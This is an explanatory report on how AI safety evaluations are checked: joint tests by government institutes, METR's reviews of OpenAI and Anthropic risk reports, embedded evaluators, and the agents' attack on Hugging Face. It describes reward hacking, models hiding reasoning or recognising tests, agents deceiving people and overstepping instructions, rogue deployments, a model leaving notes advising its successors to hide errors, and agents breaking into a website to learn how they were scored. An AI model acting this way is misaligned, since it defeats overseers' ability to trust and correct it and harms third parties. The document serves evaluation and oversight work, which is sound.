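The human verdicts were also imperfect. Most languages had few reviewers, and one of the Korean reviewers changed their mind on a second reading. The Japanese team's reviewers could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. This may have biased their verdicts towards the judge's, in which case the true disagreement was larger than reported.

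Translation changed some of the tasks. A prompt about forging handwriting became a much more innocent one about copying it in Malay. Canada's Cantonese reviewer assessed answers under Canadian law, where T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016, so a request to infringe its copyright was no longer a valid test. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. A lower score in one language could therefore come from the model, the translation, the local law or the reviewer. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the differing verdicts between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so differences between reviewers could account for up to a fifth.

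The UK led a separate cyber strand, using Mistral Large. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports over 130,000 cyber prompts, but these were 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, each run ten times. The 40 agentic tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and the UK ran each ten times in English and ten times in Korean.

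This time the institutes agreed on the cyber prompts beforehand and used Inspect throughout. They found that this saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards. It also meant they could learn less about how institutes differ when each works in its own way.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise tested models on agentic tasks. The network published the results alongside its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. Singapore led the other strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The United States was not among the participants, although the cyber strand used CAISI's version of Cybench.

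*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 fraud and leakage tasks, which Singapore ran in nine languages. Some were direct requests for something harmful. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or website containing a malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as a request to email someone who shares a name with another person in the address book.

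Since the second exercise, the network had switched from one judge model to two and stopped showing the judges' verdicts on the reviewers' main sheet. It had also begun asking reviewers to record problems such as invented facts and inconsistent reasoning.

| Measure | Lowest language | Highest language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (larger, closed), tasks passed | 33% | 57% | 46% |
| Agent B (smaller, open), tasks passed | 14% | 35% | 23% |
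| Judge C (large, closed), disagreement with reviewers | 15% | 36% | 23% |
| Judge D (smaller, open), disagreement with reviewers | 23% | 41% | 28% |

The averages for the judges come from the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages both judges were more lenient than the reviewers, but in Mandarin both were stricter. One task was to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges treated it as an innocent request. The reviewers counted it as partial compliance when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, but the judges passed some of these agents.

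The pass rates are far below those of the second exercise, where the best results for a single category reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the drop can only suggest that agents are harder to make safe. The scoring rules also make the results hard to compare, because the same incompetence could raise a score in one exercise and lower it in the other. In the second exercise, reviewers sometimes accepted an answer only because the model had misunderstood the question and written something harmless. In the third, agents failed innocent tasks when they couldn't operate their tools, and about 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed for such technical reasons.

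Even in the third exercise, an agent could appear safe because it was incompetent. Agent B scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English on leakage tasks. Canada's reviewers suspect that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, because its tools failed more often there. They expect such models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

Canada gives Agent A's English pass rate as 57%, while France gives 60%. One possible reason is that they used different rules for tasks that reviewers had marked as impossible to assess. Small choices in counting matter because 2 points is only about three of the 156 tasks.

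France and Korea also varied the method. The judge's instructions included a step for identifying the type of task, which the testers already knew, so France wrote a version without it. Korea ran Agent A five times at each of eleven temperatures and found no significant difference in its pass rates. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, but one large model did worse on fraud than a smaller model from the same family. Korea couldn't establish whether the model or the judge was responsible.

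In the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. They first ran a common baseline and then divided the variations among themselves. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than anything else. With the ordinary prompts, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts. The combined statistical analysis found that changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. An agent that lost its Python tool, for instance, could still run Python from the command line.

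On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. The testers think two other settings may explain the difference, because they limited how unlikely a word Model F could choose at any temperature. Two institutes could therefore both report a temperature of 1.15 and still be running different tests. Seah and colleagues' key findings list Model F as the sensitive one, which contradicts their detailed results, and the UK institute's summary repeats the mistake.

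Doubling Model E's token budget on Cybench to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, even though the model had run out of tokens in 81% of its failed attempts. It kept repeating plans that had already failed. AISI later found large gains from bigger budgets when it tested stronger models. The advice to raise the budget until the score levels off applies to both weaker and stronger models, but their scores level off at different budgets.

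The testers also found faults in the tasks. One Intercode prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A fault didn't always make the task impossible, so these figures don't show how many points the models lost. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task is solvable and considering whether to exclude tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of such faults.

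### American and British tests before release

The US and UK institutes also test models together before developers release them. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to cooperate and carry out at least one joint test, according to The Verge's *US and UK will work together to test AI models*. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute, which planned to work with the UK institute when suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

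Two joint reports followed late in 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. The institutes covered the same fields, including biology, hacking and software development, but each ran its own tests. Running different tests lets two institutes examine more in the short time before release than repeating the same test would. It is less useful for finding errors, because different scores on different hacking tasks don't show that either institute made a mistake. In the first network exercise, participants could catch Singapore's faulty set-up only because three institutes had run the same problems.

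The two institutes still work together, and in 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. That May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### A new name and a list of open questions

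The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* explains that the name reflects a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable evaluation methods. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new name changed little for the joint exercises, which had been about measurement from the start.

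By February 2026 the members had agreed on principles about reproducibility, transparency and the objectives of an evaluation, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They had not settled how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone, or what information evaluators should share. CAISI (2026), which hosted the San Diego meeting, called the consensus preliminary and said it reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. It also said it would keep advocating for American interests in the network, so members may agree on how to run a test but have different goals for it.

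The network had just completed its guide for outside evaluators when it met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. Industry leaders and civil society groups joined the discussions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three posts in which members give their own answers to the open questions.

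Singapore's post on testing whole systems recommends using realistic environments and measuring both the result and how the system reached it. That matches Singapore's experience in the third exercise, where some agents detected that their tools were fake.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods. It recommends withholding material that could help an attacker or end up in training data, such as hacking datasets and details of jailbreaks.

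In its post, the French institute advises evaluators who are short of time and computing power to start from the decision that the test will inform and to ask which results would change it. They can then begin with light tests and run deeper ones only where they find a signal. After Seoul, the network planned to work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Agreement without a reference value

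A joint test, like an outside re-test, can reproduce a mistake that all the testers share. In the first exercise, Singapore had the lowest score, and only its score changed. The correction was reasonable because the code and transcripts showed what had caused the gap. But institutes that search for errors only until their scores match will miss any error they share. Shared tools increase this risk. If three institutes use the same Intercode files, the wrong file name lowers all three scores, so comparing the scores won't reveal the error.

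The institutes could make a reference sample for graders, though not for models. They could write a few hundred transcripts in which the correct verdict is beyond dispute, mix them with real ones and send the set to every reviewer and judge model. This would measure graders separately from translations and models, which the second exercise couldn't do because each language had its own reviewers. Australia, Japan and Korea took a step in this direction in the third exercise by checking Singapore's English verdicts. The borderline cases that reviewers argue about most would still have no certain answer.

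The choice of models also limits what can be learned from the exercises. Open weights let institutes in several countries test the same models, but most of these models were well behind the frontier at the time. In the later exercises, the institutes also withheld which model produced each result, so an outsider who reads that Model E is sensitive to temperature can't download the model and check.

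Developers did not help run the exercises, though their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, uses the findings and cites the report on the second exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The exercises compared governments' results with each other, but a government's score may differ from a developer's for reasons that can be found only in the developer's logs. The procedure from the first exercise could handle such a difference if the developer joined as another laboratory and shared its code and transcripts, as the three institutes did.

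## Outside reviews of developers' methods and risk reports

Some developers have already let outsiders read their unpublished evidence and challenge it. The reviewers read the developer's draft, ask for whatever is missing and list the steps in the reasoning that they don't accept. They run few or no tests. This is the first of the auditor's three routes, testing the company's own process.

### The worst case for gpt-oss

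OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model in August 2025. Anyone who downloads it can train it further, and OpenAI can't recall it or add a filter later. So before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss with a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They played an attacker who has technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who can't build a model like it from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They also trained one version, which could use a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

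Wallace and colleagues tested whether either version reached "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared their versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On professional-level hacking exercises it came within 3 points of o3, and no model solved any of the cyber ranges.

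OpenAI asked METR, the biology nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI then answered questions for an hour. According to METR (2025), OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, proposed additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, and could be carried out in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

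METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The older model o3 had beaten human experts on the other three biology tests, so an error in ProtocolQA could decide whether a model counted as High. METR marked six of its recommendations as high-urgency.

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
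| Check that ProtocolQA scores are robust | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and reran all models | Implemented |
| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Had o3 plant errors in lab procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them | Implemented |
| Show how scores change with more computation per question | Published this for one evaluation | Implemented |
| State the attacker's assumed skills, data and computing power | Defined them in the paper | Implemented |
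| Separate refusals from failures of ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse | Implemented |
| State clear criteria for High capability | Described a holistic process and published no criteria | Partly addressed |

METR made 17 recommendations and counts eight as implemented. It reports that OpenAI claimed nine. The difference is probably the one recommendation that was partly addressed.

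OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) separately reports that all the reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. The two tallies don't quite match. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, the other reviewers made five, yet six of the urgent ones are not on METR's list. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests, or another reviewer may have marked as urgent something that METR had not.

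OpenAI published its reasons for declining the three remaining urgent recommendations.

1. A reviewer wanted every evaluation to use the best of several attempts. OpenAI had tried this in part elsewhere and expected little further gain.

2. A reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same safety signal.

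3. A reviewer wanted to know how far an open model could fill the gaps left when closed models refuse. OpenAI had found that closed models hardly ever refused on these tests, most of which use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the comparison would show little.

The third reason is convincing. The first relies on a forecast of a result that OpenAI could have measured with more runs. The second is sound, but by keeping ProtocolQA, OpenAI also kept the only one of the original four tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. The outcome did not depend on ProtocolQA alone, because o3 also fell short of experts on a troubleshooting test that OpenAI added. OpenAI also gave METR its reasons for declining less urgent recommendations, but it explains only these three in the model card.

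The review made the main result more credible. OpenAI added training data aimed at ProtocolQA, as reviewers had suggested, and gpt-oss still did worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. That is better evidence that the model lacks the capability than the same result without the added training would have been.

The criteria for High remained in dispute. METR raised them again after the paper came out, and OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, its reasoning or how it had registered them. Although this is only one open item, it is important because OpenAI argued that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 and that o3 is below High, and outsiders can check only the first claim.

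METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one from its discussion of the criteria for High. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions, but readers can't see how the paper changed on the point METR cared about most.

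### Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report

METR's next published review covered a complete argument about risk. Anthropic (2025) argued that its Opus 4 model posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that the model would act on its own against its developer's intentions and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's three main claims were that Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist between interactions. Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as poisoning a later model's training data.

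According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of the report on August 20, and later an internal review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a capability or penalised it for writing down thoughts about deception.

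METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose answers did not differ substantially from the company's. A single interview gives little protection against false answers, but later reviewers could interview more people in the same way.

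The checklist led to an important correction. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and Anthropic relied on reading that text to catch hidden motives. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its report. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning.

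Outside tests of the model probably would not have established this, because the answer was in Anthropic's training records. Anthropic has moved away from such pressure in newer models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that drafting it and working with the reviewers supported changes of this kind.

METR and Anthropic still disagreed about what the correction implied. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model of this ability could conceal a hidden motive everywhere without reasoning about it in writing. METR replied that concealment might need no reasoning. Training could have given the model a habit of leaving such thoughts out, much as a person can avoid a subject without deciding to each time. The model might also have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about it, and METR thought this weakened Anthropic's alignment tests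 more than Anthropic admitted.

Cheating in training raised a similar problem. Anthropic penalised the reward hacking it caught, which could teach a model either to stop cheating or to hide it better. Anthropic observed that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as cheating in its code. It argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model were learning to hide its cheating. METR did not find this obvious, so it considered the equal rates weak evidence.

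In other objections, METR disputed a piece of evidence but not the conclusion. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complicated plans, but METR considered the two largely unrelated. METR also thought that Opus 4 might do hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, but it did not think this would make the model a sabotage risk.

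An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, so at least 11 of the original issues no longer appear. Readers can't see which ones, because METR published only the final version.

Anthropic also asked METR to publicly assess its redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable. The only redacted material that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing power used for Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of that computing power but could not directly verify them.

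Bowman and colleagues write that Anthropic's team does not endorse every concern in the reviews and that more time might have resolved some of them. They chose to publish the report and both reviews without waiting for a consensus. This was sensible, because readers learn more from a stated disagreement than from a compromise text.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were no longer useful because the model did too well on them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its harness and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

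METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several faults in the employee survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. The form included a statement that it was a main input for ruling a dangerous capability level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought such wording could push people towards low answers.

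Five of the 16 nevertheless gave higher answers at first. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Because Anthropic followed up only on the high answers, it could correct overestimates but not underestimates. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

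That leaves 15 clear answers, all of them no. Even if they came from a random sample of researchers, up to 18% of all researchers could still say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR rated the small sample as a minor problem. It was more worried that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, which it had seen in its earlier experiments with software developers.

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic had asked about full automation, but METR pointed out that research could speed up enormously before that. Progress could become dangerously fast if AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, even if people still chose the research direction. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought that was probably right but wanted an explicit argument that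 AI research would be automated before, for example, dangerous work in biology.

In both this review and the one on sabotage, METR gave separate grades for Anthropic's reasoning, its presentation of the evidence and the truth of each claim. The table shows some of these grades. The 2026 grades assume corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
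|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Significant issue | Significant issue | Yes |
| 2025: Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly |
| 2025: Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly |
| 2026: Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields | Significant issue | Sufficient | Yes |
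| 2026: This is enough to consider the risk low | Significant issue | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| 2026: The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issue | Sufficient | Yes |

In 2026 METR accepted the capability claim and the risk claim in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, but not the reasoning that connected them. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own evaluations supported the conclusion, and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

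METR's agreement therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.6 turned out to be low-risk, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough evidence when it released the model, because nobody has months of public use to draw on before a release. The same problem arose in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, called several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been deployed for weeks without a major incident.

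The review of the research section took two months. Anthropic shared its evidence on March 6, and METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. In May, METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the expected corrections, so readers can see what changed. Anthropic was to disclose the missing survey answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. Both corrections concern how Anthropic described the survey, and they leave the survey's design and the gaps in the argument unchanged.

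Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review, but it did not do so or redact anything. It had also allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a review.

### Four companies in one report

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It made its own assessment, as an auditor does on the second route, instead of checking a company's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

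The assessment covers February 16 to March 16, 2026. Using a fixed window allowed METR to assess each company as a whole, including its unreleased models, and makes it possible to repeat the assessment periodically. A review tied to a product launch would miss risks that arise while a company uses a stronger model privately.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. METR also requested non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them, how the company monitored them and how fast progress was. The companies stated, for example, that they hadn't intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Such statements help METR decide how much to trust the reasoning, but because they cover only intentional training, they don't rule out the indirect pressure that Anthropic at first reported as negligible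 in 2025.

METR combined these answers with its own tests, public reports and incidents that companies disclosed privately. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges among the evidence on capabilities. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

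METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it robust against a company's determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could make public. METR then wrote the joint report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, and METR made minor edits for accuracy, but no company had a right to approve the text, which made the report more independent than the earlier reviews.

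The companies could still remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR therefore stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redaction removed information important to its conclusions. This gives readers some assurance about the finding on rogue deployments. It is much less useful for finding out which company has the weakest monitoring, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR also admits that it judged subjectively which redactions were important, and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

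A company could also leave the pilot without anyone outside knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR says its work depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected the pilot's design. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. In its *Progress Report*, METR still calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That may be true, but METR also says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

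Because the private reports have not been published, outsiders can't tell whether any company disputed METR's findings or how METR replied. The reviews of Anthropic's reports are less independent, but they are better evidence of how a developer and a reviewer work through a disagreement.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to make the tests possible. They published their findings in parallel that August.

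Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most respects. The second finding deserves some trust because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had since released, improved on several of the problems.

In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The companies could agree on those figures and still disagree about which behaviour is better, because a doctor may prefer no answer to an unreliable one, while a student doing a quiz may prefer a guess.

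Each company used its own tests, so they had no common score to reconcile. Each also knew much more about setting up its own models than its rival's, and Anthropic warned that the results were not exact comparisons. The exercise shows that competitors can give each other unusual access and publish criticism without an outside arbiter, but it did not test whether they could resolve a dispute about a score that mattered to a release.

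### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Reviewers also have to explain unplanned events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI, METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research published reports on the break-in on August 26. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the reports found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

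Agreement on the number of agents involved still leaves open why they attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Both goals concern the score, so in either case the attack was an extreme attempt to do well on a test rather than to harm Hugging Face. But the two goals suggest different future behaviour. Agents seeking answers have little reason to attack if no answer key exists, while agents trying to learn what earns a reward may look for that information in any evaluation.

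Why the agents attacked is harder to verify than how many took part. Logs record which agents acted, but an investigator has to infer their purpose from what they wrote, and an agent's stated reason may be incomplete. The 1,200 agents also may not have shared a single motive. Some may have started the attack for one reason, and others may have joined because their instructions or their peers led them to.

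METR depended on OpenAI for the records. The original plan was for its investigators to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. The data had limitations, and OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments. METR also used an AI model to analyse the transcripts, and a critic objected that the same model was responsible for some of the bad behaviour. People could check a random sample of the model's readings by hand, much as the government institutes checked their automatic judges, but reports that rely on the same records can still share the same errors.

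### How often do such reviews work?

A single successful case shows that a procedure can work. Anthropic corrected a wrong answer about its training because METR asked a second time. OpenAI repaired a test and tried a harder attack on its own model. These changes would be worthwhile even if most reviews achieved nothing.

The cases can't show how often reviews succeed, because the developers chose to take part. In October 2026 METR listed 22 risk assessments on its website and marked 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three were evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Every listed review of a developer's methods or risk report was a partnership. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it access to and free use of their models, which it also needs for its other research.

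Companies could leave the Frontier Risk Report after seeing their private reports without readers knowing. If eight had joined and four had left this way, the public version could look the same as it does now. Nothing indicates that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. Similarly, METR agreed with the conclusion in all three reviews of Anthropic's reports from October 2025 to May 2026, but this doesn't show that risk reports are usually right, because a developer has less reason to invite a reviewer it expects to reject its conclusion.

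A body outside the company's management can hold the power to order a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, could request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when the commentator thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did review part of the risk report in November, and the agreements that developers made in the autumn of 2026 promise outsiders closer access. Publishing a notice at the start of every review would take a developer little effort and would let readers count the reviews that were never published.

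## Evaluators working inside AI companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei wanted these evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have editorial independence.

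Until then, most outside evaluators had tested nearly finished models from outside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The risk before release also depends partly on the company's own controls. An evaluator inside the company could also settle some factual disputes quickly. In 2025, for example, Anthropic corrected a wrong answer about its training only after METR asked for details. An evaluator with employee-like access could have checked the training records.

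METR had already tried the arrangement on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first of its kind. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production have long worked on site with a legal right to enter, whereas evaluators enter an AI company by invitation and on terms negotiated with the company.

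### What the evaluators asked for

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions for credible evaluations.

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.

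2. Companies should host several organisations with different expertise. They should encourage evaluators to publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's employees.

3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to go straight to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.

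4. Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing them. Evaluators also need funding that will continue if they criticise their host.

5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Publishing differing conclusions would do the most to help outsiders follow a disagreement. Suppose three evaluators study the same training run, and one finds that it rewarded the model for deceiving people. In a joint report, they might call the results mostly reassuring. If each evaluator published its own conclusion, readers could ask what the dissenter had examined that the others hadn't. Employees' dissent could be just as informative, because the people who built a safeguard may know that the company's public claim about it is too strong.

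### Testing a stated claim

For risks from scheming, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify them. Disagreements are easier to resolve when both parties are arguing about the same claim.

Apollo is to try this at OpenAI, one of four organisations that signed agreements with the company on November 16. It will assess four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer. thezvi quotes them from the announcement. In plainer words, they are:

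- Nothing in training rewarded models for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) don't bring it out.
- No model has tried it while working inside OpenAI.
- If a model did reason about subverting its developer, that reasoning could be detected.

To check the claim about training, Apollo will get relevant code and data, the rewards the model received and its reasoning where available, and will be able to question versions of the model saved during training. Apollo could refute the claim by finding tasks on which the model earned more reward when it concealed something. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Whether that counts against the claim depends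 on whether the training rewarded the notes and whether Sol is among the models Apollo may examine, because OpenAI limits access to agreed models and periods.

If Apollo gets a model to attempt subversion, the claim about evaluations is false. If Apollo fails, a critic can still say that the tests were too weak, because the claim includes the word "strong". Apollo and OpenAI could avoid some of that dispute by agreeing beforehand how much effort and which kinds of attack would count as strong.

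One logged attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use, but confirming the claim would require checking everything the models did. If Apollo reads a random sample of 3,000 internal sessions and sees no attempt, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 1,000 contains a visible attempt. A million sessions could still include up to 1,000 with visible attempts. If only half of all attempts are visible in the model's reasoning, the upper limit rises to 2,000 sessions with attempts of any kind.

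The evidence on internal use, like much of the evidence from evaluations, is therefore only as strong as the claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable. Apollo plans to cover these three claims in one report and the training claim in another, which makes sense because the three depend heavily on each other. It could test detectability by instructing a model to subvert its developer and counting how often its reasoning reveals the subversion. But a model that subverts its developer without being instructed to may reveal less in its reasoning.

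If Apollo concludes that training did incentivize subversion and OpenAI disagrees, they will at least be looking at the same run and rewards, whereas outside testers often can't be sure they have the same model as the developer. They may still disagree about what the rewards taught. A task that rewarded the model for not disclosing a mistake might have taught it to deceive people or merely to be careless. OpenAI could retrain the model without the task and see whether it still fails to disclose mistakes, but only OpenAI could run that experiment at full scale.

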